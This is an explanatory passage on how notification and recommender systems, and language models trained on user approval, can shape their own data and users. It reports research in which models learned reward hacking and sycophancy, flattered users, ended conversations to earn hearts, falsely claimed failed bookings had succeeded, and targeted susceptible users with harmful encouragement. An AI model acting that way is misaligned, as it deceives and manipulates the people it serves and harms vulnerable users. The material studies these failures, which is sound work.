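A stable model can still perform poorly. In use, the relevant loss is the performative risk, the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. A performatively optimal model has the lowest such risk. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining settles on the worst model available. In a messaging version, the app chooses how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into strength-training tips. People's interest is always 0.8 times the effort, because good tips create interest. The net benefit is effort × interest − effort² / 2, where the last term accounts for the effort itself. For any fixed level of interest, the best effort equals that interest.

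| Effort | Interest it creates | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 0 (where retraining settles) | 0 | 0 |

At full effort the app observes interest of 0.80, so it cuts its effort to match. Interest then falls to 0.64, and the app cuts again. Each cut is correct given the data the app has, but it eventually abandons tips that would have been worthwhile at full effort. By then nobody is interested, so the app's log would seem to confirm the decision.

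Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. In this example their limit is 1.6, but effort can vary only from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is useless. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how people respond to different models and accounting for that response when optimising. A team could estimate the response by trying several levels of effort on different groups, which ordinary retraining never does.

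The optimal model minimises only the loss the team chose. In the notification example, squared error is lowest when the app predicts 75% for active users, although only 67.5% of them then open the message. Exaggerated predictions widen the gap between the two groups, which makes each person's behaviour easier to predict. A system that accounted for its own influence would therefore reduce its error partly by changing its users' behaviour.

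### Incentives to change the user

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system gains an incentive to change the data it later receives. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting better, by making people's interests more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. An algorithm that optimises only the current reward normally doesn't learn to do the last two, because their benefits come later.

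The researchers found that an outer layer of selection could restore the incentive. They trained 20 simulated news recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with altered copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy improved faster than without this selection, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed sooner. Each recommender still learned only from immediate results, but the selection step favoured those that happened to have made their audience more predictable.

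The simulation had these shifts built in, so it shows how selection can exploit them but not how common they are. Product teams run a similar outer layer when they test several versions of an app for a month and keep the one with the most active users. A bandit that scores each message separately could then become part of a process that rewards long-term influence, even if nobody intended this.

A system that explicitly optimises over a long horizon has an incentive from the start to change users in ways that raise opens. Suppose Ines opens 30% of factual messages. She has a 25% chance of opening the first message that compares her with others, but receiving it makes her more competitive, and she then opens 40% of such messages. A system that optimises only for the next day sends facts. Over ten daily messages, facts bring an expected 3 opens and comparisons bring 0.25 + 9 × 0.40 = 3.85,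 so a system that optimises over all ten days sends comparisons. It would also help her form a walking habit if that raised opens. The reward measures only opens, not whether she would welcome or regret the change.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of system in a simulation. The simulated users gradually came to prefer the content they expected to see, and some preferences made them more predictable and so more profitable to serve. The researchers scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

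| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, also rewarded on the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users gained nothing from what they chose, judged by their original tastes. Rewarding the long-horizon system on all three scores removed most of this harm and reduced its engagement by 30%. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, but less. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that this won't be true of every real setting.

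### Language models and conversations they have shaped

The same problem arises with people's judgements of AI responses. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could improve its results by changing what people prefer.

Retraining a language model on its own successful conversations can narrow its style even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose a model writes half its messages in a playful style and half in a plain one. People reply to 50% of the playful messages and 40% of the plain ones. Each month, the team retrains the model to imitate the messages that got replies. The playful share rises to 56% after one month and 90% after ten, even though people would still reply to 40% of plain messages. If people also came to expect playful messages and began to ignore plain ones, the shift would be faster, and the log would make it look as if users had always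 wanted mostly playful messages.

Meta's character models learn from conversations with earlier versions. When a model trained on recent conversations got more engagement than one trained on older ones, the recent conversations may have better reflected users' current interests, or users may have grown used to the style of recent versions. Comparing the two models on current users can't distinguish these explanations, because the users in both test groups had already talked to the earlier versions.

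### Do recommendations change attitudes?

Experiments with real people have mostly found smaller shifts than the simulations might suggest. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that resembled YouTube. After a first video on gun control or the minimum wage, participants chose what to watch next from four recommendations at a time. Some got recommendations that mostly shared the last video's political slant, while others got an even mix. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the method.

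In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes.

Longer exposure doesn't necessarily change people's wider habits either. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), participants watched around 70 videos by progressive-minded creators during the 2024 US election campaign. Their other YouTube viewing did not change substantially. But the median participant watched almost 1,000 videos in that time, so the 70 were a small part of the total.

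Some experiments have found that changing how social media posts are ranked affects users. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that showing people more hostile political posts increased their negative emotions and showing them fewer reduced them, while seven other political attitudes did not change significantly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings. Three of the ten outcomes chosen in advance changed significantly, including polarisation, which fell.

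*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a lasting effect. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval: 0.04 to 0.21). If views follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

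Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it, probably because it had changed whom they followed. Among those who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They kept following these accounts, so even a chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed the comparison group. A messaging app could have a similar lasting effect if it steered people into groups or goals and based later messages on them.

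People had chosen their original feed themselves, so the asymmetry could also arise because those who had picked the chronological one react differently to an algorithm. Still, the result makes studies that only switch an algorithm off less reassuring. Gauthier and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 that did this and found no detectable change in political attitudes, but such a test can't measure an effect that persists after the algorithm is switched off.

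### What short studies can exclude

The YouTube-style experiments suggest that a single session of slanted recommendations is unlikely to change the average viewer's opinions greatly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't address the effects of long-term exposure or the effects on especially susceptible people.

Slow effects are hard to detect. Suppose messages shifted an attitude by 0.02 standard deviations a month. A one-month trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Such a short trial also couldn't show whether the shifts would add up, reaching 0.24 standard deviations after a year (twice the effect on X), or fade as people got used to the messages.

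Political opinions may also be harder to change than the habits a messaging app affects, such as which reminders someone notices or whether they compare themselves with others. The small effects on political opinions are therefore only weak evidence about those habits.

Experiments with a few thousand participants can measure how a large platform's algorithm affects people, but not what happens when the algorithm retrains on data from people it has already affected, because the participants contribute almost nothing to its training data. To observe the effects of retraining, a team would have to give separate groups of users separate models for many months, and train each model only on its own group's responses.

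## What notification and recommender platforms learned about short-term engagement

Platforms with millions of users can measure slow effects that a small trial would miss, but they often decide on a change before those effects appear. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the test used to decide whether to launch a feature typically runs for one or two weeks. To judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months, platforms compare the new version with a holdout, a random group that did not get the new features. The two tests can produce opposite results for the same change.

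Suppose an app starts sending 1,000 people a second message every day. While all of them keep notifications on, the extra message adds 50 visits a day. But each week it leads 10 people to turn notifications off, and each of them then makes one fewer visit every two days.

| Time since the change | Visits added per day | Visits lost per day | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 49 | 10 | +39 |
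| 10 weeks | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| 26 weeks | 37 | 130 | −93 |

A two-week test would support the change. It might count the 20 people who had turned notifications off by then, but it couldn't measure how much less they would use the app in the following months.

Some of the damage is even harder to detect early. People who learn to ignore an app's notifications may never turn them off. Bo Zhao, an engineer at Pinterest, points out in a talk that email providers such as Gmail penalise senders who email too often by sending more of their later emails to spam. Nextdoor writes in *Nextdoor Notifications* that sending more notifications can greatly increase short-term engagement, but that sending too many makes even the most interested people unsubscribe.

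A falling click rate can be an early warning that notifications are annoying people, even when they use the app more. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) reports a one-week test of rules for timing notifications. Compared with no timing rule, a rule based on the badge count (the number on an app's icon) increased use of the app but lowered the click rate, which the researchers took as a sign that the rule might annoy people. Their own method increased sessions by 1.86% and the click rate by 2.51%, but a week is too short to find out whether people would tire of it.

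### How Facebook decides what to send

As mentioned earlier, Facebook's software tries to allow for delayed harm by predicting whether a push will lead someone to turn push notifications off. The full process that Meta describes has six steps:

1. An event, such as a friend's post, creates a possible notification.
2. The software removes notifications that the person's settings rule out, then applies integrity checks.
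3. It scores each remaining notification by its type, its similarity to other items and how well it matches what the person usually interacts with.
4. It predicts how the person will respond and decides whether to show the notification inside Facebook.
5. It repeats the scoring and prediction to decide whether to push the notification to the person's phone.
6. When the person opens the notifications tab, it ranks everything there by score.

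Reactions and comments on someone's own posts reach the tab without passing through the scoring in steps 3 and 4.

The software also predicts whether the person wants the notification. But the signals Meta lists for this prediction are past clicks on similar notifications, the type of device, and the time since the person last used Facebook or looked at their notifications. These signals would do little to distinguish someone who clicks out of habit from someone who wants the notification.

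### A year of fewer notifications

Facebook also tested sending people far fewer notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes the company's data scientists on the results. Visits fell at first, and a two-week test would have led the team to conclude that fewer notifications harm Facebook. But the team suspected that people who were happier with the service would eventually use it more, so they ran the test for a year. Use slowly recovered, and by the end of the year people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

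The team attributes the recovery to people coming back more often on their own when they were interrupted less. Better selection may also have contributed, because the team recommends sending only the most relevant notifications, such as those a model predicts people will rate 5 out of 5. A messaging team that cut its volume at random might not see the same recovery.

The result did not lead platforms in general to send fewer notifications. The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024), citing data reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that nearly every major social media app, including Facebook and Instagram, sent more notifications in January 2024 than in July 2023.

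### Counting only the visits a notification adds

Counting clicks also credits a notification with visits that would have happened without it, as in the earlier example of messages sent at noon. In 2022, Meta described how Instagram dealt with this for a daily notification that lists new stories, the short posts that disappear after a day. Instagram had been using a model to drop notifications that were unlikely to be clicked. The click rate rose, but many of the remaining notifications went to active users who would have seen the stories anyway.

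Instagram's engineers replaced the predicted click with the predicted added effect:

added effect = chance of being active if the app sends the notification − chance of being active if it doesn't

Suppose Instagram can send a notification to Ines or Omar, but not both. Ines uses the app nearly every day, and Omar uses it about twice a week.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of being active with the notification | Chance without it | Added effect |
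|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Omar | 10% | 36% | 30% | 6 points |

The click model ranks Ines above Omar. But 100 notifications to people like Ines would bring 40 clicks and only one extra active person. The same number sent to people like Omar would bring 10 clicks and six extra active people.

To estimate the added effect of sending a notification, Instagram's engineers dropped each eligible one with a probability of 50%, then trained a neural network on the results.

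Meta also had to keep the number of notifications steady. The model's estimates drifted over time, so a fixed cut-off would have let through too many on some days and too few on others. Meta therefore converted each estimate into its position among recent estimates, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. To send 30% of notifications, for example, the software sends those with a position of 0.7 or above. Meta reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications than with the click model and saw no decline in engagement, but gives no figures.

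Dropping one notification at random shows what that notification adds but not how a person's habits change after months of getting more or fewer of them. Choosing notifications by their predicted added effect also directs them towards people who use the app less. Some of these people may welcome a reminder, but others may have cut back on purpose.

### Penalties for repetition

A system that learns from clicks can also send too much of the same thing. If Ines often clicks on her friend Ana's stories, the software will keep notifying her about them and may leave out other friends or types of post that she also likes. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) warns that such repetitive notifications can feel like spam and lead people to turn them off.

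Instagram now multiplies each notification's relevance score by a penalty factor:

final score = relevance × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × ...

Each kind of similarity, such as the same author or the same type of post, has its own term. In the basic version, p is 1 if a recent notification was similar enough in that respect and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose another of Ana's stories has a relevance of 0.10, and a video by a different friend has 0.06. Ines has recently had notifications about Ana and about stories, but none about this friend or videos. If the weight is 0.4 for a repeated author and 0.3 for a repeated type of post, Ana's story scores 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042. The video keeps its 0.06, so Instagram sends the notification about the video. Duolingo's bandit also penalised recent templates, but it compared them as wholes, whereas Instagram's method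 can detect that two different notifications concern the same person.

Meta reports that the change significantly reduced the number of notifications per day and raised the click rate. The higher click rate is weak evidence by itself, because removing the notifications that people click least always raises the average. If an app sends 100 notifications and gets 10 clicks, then drops 40 that had brought only one click, its click rate rises from 10% to 15% even though total clicks fall from 10 to 9. A team also needs to check whether people use the app as much as before and whether fewer of them turn notifications off.

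### Pricing in the people who leave

Pinterest accounted for the loss from unsubscribes when choosing how many notifications to send. According to Yan, it first collected data by giving each user a random weekly limit on notifications and recording who unsubscribed.

Its engineers trained the model on the limit rather than the number of notifications people received. Suppose 100 people have a limit of seven a week, and ten of them unsubscribe after the first notification. The log would contain ten people who received one notification and unsubscribed, and 90 who received seven and stayed. A model trained on the number received would predict that sending one notification a week drives people away and sending seven keeps them. If it were trained on the limit, it would correctly estimate a 10% unsubscribe rate for a limit of seven.

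A second model predicted how many days people would be active in the fifth week after unsubscribing, which gave their behaviour time to settle. Pinterest then estimated the value of each volume of notifications:

value = chance of unsubscribing × activity after unsubscribing + chance of staying × activity at that volume

In the following example, someone who unsubscribes is active one day a week.

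| Notifications per week | Chance of unsubscribing | Active days a week if subscribed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 7 | 2% | 3.02 | 2.98 |

Seven notifications make subscribers slightly more active, but the loss of subscribers outweighs the gain in activity. In live tests, Pinterest's method sent 6% to 24% fewer notifications, raised the click rate by 11% to 31% and raised measures of site engagement by 1% to 3%. Like Instagram's method, it moved notifications from very active users to less active ones. The most active group got fewer emails with no significant drop in use, while people active one to three days in four weeks got more emails and used the site more.

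Twitter also set notification limits for each user. One of its measures was activity two months later, because people may respond eagerly at first and then lose interest. Yan reports that the limits raised daily active users by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, with no significant drop in the number of people who kept notifications on.

### Twitter's 33-day test

A daily limit is crude because a person might want many notifications during a breaking news event and none on a quiet day. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Twitter that decided separately whether to send each notification. Counting only immediate opens gives no reason to withhold a notification, so the system also counted future opens.

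In the logs, people who had opened several notifications in a row were more likely than usual to open the next one, and people who had ignored several were less likely.

Suppose Ines normally opens 20% of her notifications and will get ten more this week. If she opens today's, her rate for the next ten rises to 21%, which adds 0.1 later opens, for a total gain of 1.1. If she ignores it, her rate falls to 19%, which reduces later opens by 0.1. If she has a 3% chance of opening today's notification, sending it changes the expected number of opens by 0.03 × 1.1 − 0.97 × 0.1 = −0.064, so the system should send it only if the chance exceeds about 8.3%.

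The notifications Twitter sent may not have caused all of the pattern in the logs. Someone who opens notifications only at weekends would also produce runs of opens and runs of ignored notifications, whatever Twitter sent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested versions with different assumptions about how much of the pattern was causal. They ran the test for 33 days so that a temporary gain would have time to reverse. The table compares some of these versions with Twitter's existing rule, which was to send a notification if the predicted chance of the user opening it exceeded a threshold.

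| Version | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users | People with notifications on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything up to the usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% | +0.08% |
| Send everything, with the limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% | −0.08% |
| Count future opens, assuming 20% cause and effect (limit raised by two) | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% | +0.09% |
| Count future opens, assuming 40% cause and effect (usual limit) | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% | +0.10% |

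O'Brien and colleagues prefer the third version because it improved on the existing rule by every measure, although none of the changes in the last column was statistically significant. But a team that looked only at daily active users would have chosen to send everything, even after 33 days. The published rates imply that people opened the extra notifications in the first row about a sixth as often as usual, yet these notifications still brought some people back to the app.

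Facebook's year-long test suggests that such a gain could later turn into a loss, but Twitter's test was too short to show whether it would. Users also turn notifications off so rarely that even a large platform had trouble measuring small changes in the rate over a month. A small app could not rely on this rate to detect a problem in time.

### Removing quality terms from a ranking

Recommenders have the same conflict between quick reactions and lasting use. Platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, but most also include quality terms, which raise or lower a post's score according to features such as whether it is clickbait. These terms usually reduce engagement at first.

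Cunningham and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms. The largest effects came from switching off the terms against clickbait and against "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. A team that relied on the first month's results would have removed the quality terms for everyone.

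YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or similar to tabloids. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began ranking by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks dropped at first, and retention later rose.

This evidence is mostly secondhand. Facebook's one-month result comes from an internal document and its two-year result from a 2023 book, and they may have measured activity differently. The YouTube figures come from a company employee quoted in another book. Platforms may also be more willing to discuss cases where quality helped. Still, participants from several platforms told the workshop that many kinds of quality measure increased long-term retention.

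Holdouts can also show whether many small gains add up. Suppose a team launches ten changes in a year and each raises visits by 0.4% in a two-week test. Together they should raise visits by about 4%. If the holdout shows only a 1% difference, most of the gains have faded or the changes have interfered with each other. The comparison has to count people who stopped using the app as zero visits, because otherwise losing occasional users would raise the average.

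A holdout doesn't identify which of the ten changes caused the problem. It also requires the platform to keep some people on a version it believes is worse, possibly for years.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Even people who keep using a service over the long run may dislike much of what it shows them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users directly what they wanted to see. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

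The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose did slightly better overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the political tweets it chose did worse, by 0.18. The ranking's choices also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (0.17) and angrier (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12).

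According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Their survey suggests that only a little of this extra time reflected a stronger preference for the tweets. But the survey covered only one set of tweets per person, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. People may also understate to researchers how much angry political content they want.

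Asking people what they want has its own drawbacks. When researchers re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted, the top ten contained less anger and hostility. But hostility fell mainly because the new ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a different method. The study covered 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants reported their personal values using a standard set of 19 that includes tradition and caring. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed.

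People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The values they ranked highest correlated at 0.30 with those most common in the posts, but at −0.15 with those that X's ranking promoted, so the ranking tended to favour posts at odds with what people said they cared about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a mismatch for Democrats but a very slight match for Republicans.

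Replies may explain part of this. Participants' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, presumably because people often reply to disagree. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, this weighting would create a loop in which the system shows them more such posts and gets more replies.

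Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. Replies made up only 6.8% (about 65) of the 961 reactions they analysed. Still, the risk is clear in a messaging app. If Ines replies "stop telling me this" to a coaching text, a system that rewards replies would count the text as a success.

### What engagement ranking gets right

Replacing an engagement-based feed with a chronological one also has drawbacks. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people in long-running groups with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay, and that these effects lasted for months or years. Twitter users in a group that had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In experiments in 2020, mostly chronological feeds reduced average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10%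 on Instagram.

In an earlier Facebook test, time spent had dropped by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. A short test can therefore underestimate a ranking's benefits as well as its harms.

Chronological feeds don't guarantee better content. In the 2020 experiments, they increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. People in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 8% more posts that nearly broke its abuse rules. But the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used quality measures, so the results don't show that ranking by engagement alone would improve quality.

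A less hostile feed does not always reduce use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the alternative rankings together reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The Facebook result is consistent with a ranking that already came close to maximising time spent. X's ranking evidently did not, so X could have changed it without reducing time spent.

Even if a system maximised long-run use perfectly, its users might be no better off. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.25). After seven weeks, 82% of those who switched were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not significantly change users' well-being. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, cited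 by Cunningham and colleagues, found that a major ranking change made no difference to general well-being compared with a six-month holdout.

Measuring a health app by retention can even make a success look like a failure. If Ines gets into the habit of walking every day and deletes the app because she no longer needs reminders, the app has done its job but lost a user. A system trained to maximise long-run use would learn to avoid that outcome.

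## How training on user approval produces flattery and manipulation

A bandit that chooses among fixed templates can do no more damage than its worst template. If the walking app used heart emojis as its reward, Ines might get the most cheerful of its four templates every day, but staff would have read all four beforehand. A language model trained on the same reward can write messages that nobody on the team planned. It might tell her that 3,100 steps is a fine total and that she has earned an evening on the sofa, because people like hearing that.

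Training on user approval can produce flattery and manipulation without any intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes any feature that raises the score more common, whether or not it helps the reader. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose. When the reward is approval, one likely result is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

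### Training on hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained a language model to earn more of these reactions.

The team chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Hearts predicted this better than thumbs-up ratings did. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but friendlier people may both give more hearts and stay longer, whatever the chatbot writes.

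Meta then trained a reward model on a million responses. It raised the share of responses with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate the data would have contained very few. Given up to ten turns of conversation, the reward model estimated the chance that the latest response would get a heart. It gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages, many of them farewells. It sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data helped only slightly.

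The team used this reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Two other reward models, trained on experts' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team trained three versions, with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and was trained on the best one, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

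| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version (95% interval: 0.7% to 18.7%) and by 28% with the aggressive one (18.7% to 37.4%). These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger and the smaller gain could be chance. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions.

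The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. The aggressive version began to end conversations that had barely started. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with good wishes and a goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more.

Saying goodbye more often can explain only a small part of the gain. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of responses would raise the total by about 2%, far less than the observed 28%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

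Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People tend to give hearts when a conversation ends, and a question keeps it going. In a coaching app, this would reduce one of the most useful things a coach does. If Ines wrote that she had missed three walks, the app would be more likely to encourage her and less likely to ask what had got in the way.

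Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. But the moderate version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A team that looked only for obviously strange conversations would have missed these changes.

### Rewarding longer conversations at Chai

Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, had earlier tried almost the opposite reward. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the company's researchers labelled a response as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and labelled the last response or two before the user left as failures. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose the best of four drafts from a small language model.

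Under this label, a pleasant goodnight message always counts as a failure, because the user leaves after it. At Meta, the same message would probably have counted as a success. Neither team meant to teach its model about farewells, but Meta's reward encouraged ending conversations early, while this label encouraged keeping people talking.

Chai also tried predicting whether users would press a button to get a different response. In a 30-day test, the researchers gave new users one of three reward models or none. The table shows the change compared with no reward model.

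| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether users came back. Users usually request a different response because something was wrong with the first, so avoiding such requests probably improved the conversation itself. More data lengthened conversations further, and the largest gain in any of Chai's tests was about 70%.

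Data from Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo also suggest that long conversations are a poor goal. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), the people with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average. This is only a correlation, and some of these people may have been curious visitors who had one long chat and never meant to return.

Chai measured only use and immediate approval, so its results can't establish whether the extra conversation was good for people, or whether some of it came from users who were trying to leave.

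### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update made several changes at once, including the use of memory, newer data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

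OpenAI gave no figures for the weights, but a made-up example shows how dilution could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 points lower. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points higher, so training rewards flattery even though the main signal still scores it 1 point lower.

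Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test could hardly have settled the matter, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

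On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, which removed much of the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update combined so many changes that we can't tell from it how sycophantic the model would have become if OpenAI had added only the thumbs ratings.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A company can't ethically let a chatbot keep learning to mislead real people just to find out how bad it becomes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They then repeated the following steps:

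1. The current model talks to thousands of simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, rates the responses.
3. The researchers label especially well-rated conversations as thumbs-up and especially badly rated ones as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes responses like the first group more likely and responses like the second less likely.

They chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

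| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and sometimes explain how to act on it |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim it had worked, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a first risky act, such as smoking | Advice that led to the act, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the risks and push the user towards it |
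| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma 2, another model family, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

Many people in real therapy value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which only some users rewarded harmful support. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the background suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target them when the researchers used other differences to distinguish them instead.

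The following made-up approval rates show why targeting pays.

| | Approval of honest advice | Approval of harmful support |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (2%) | 30% | 90% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 60% | 10% |

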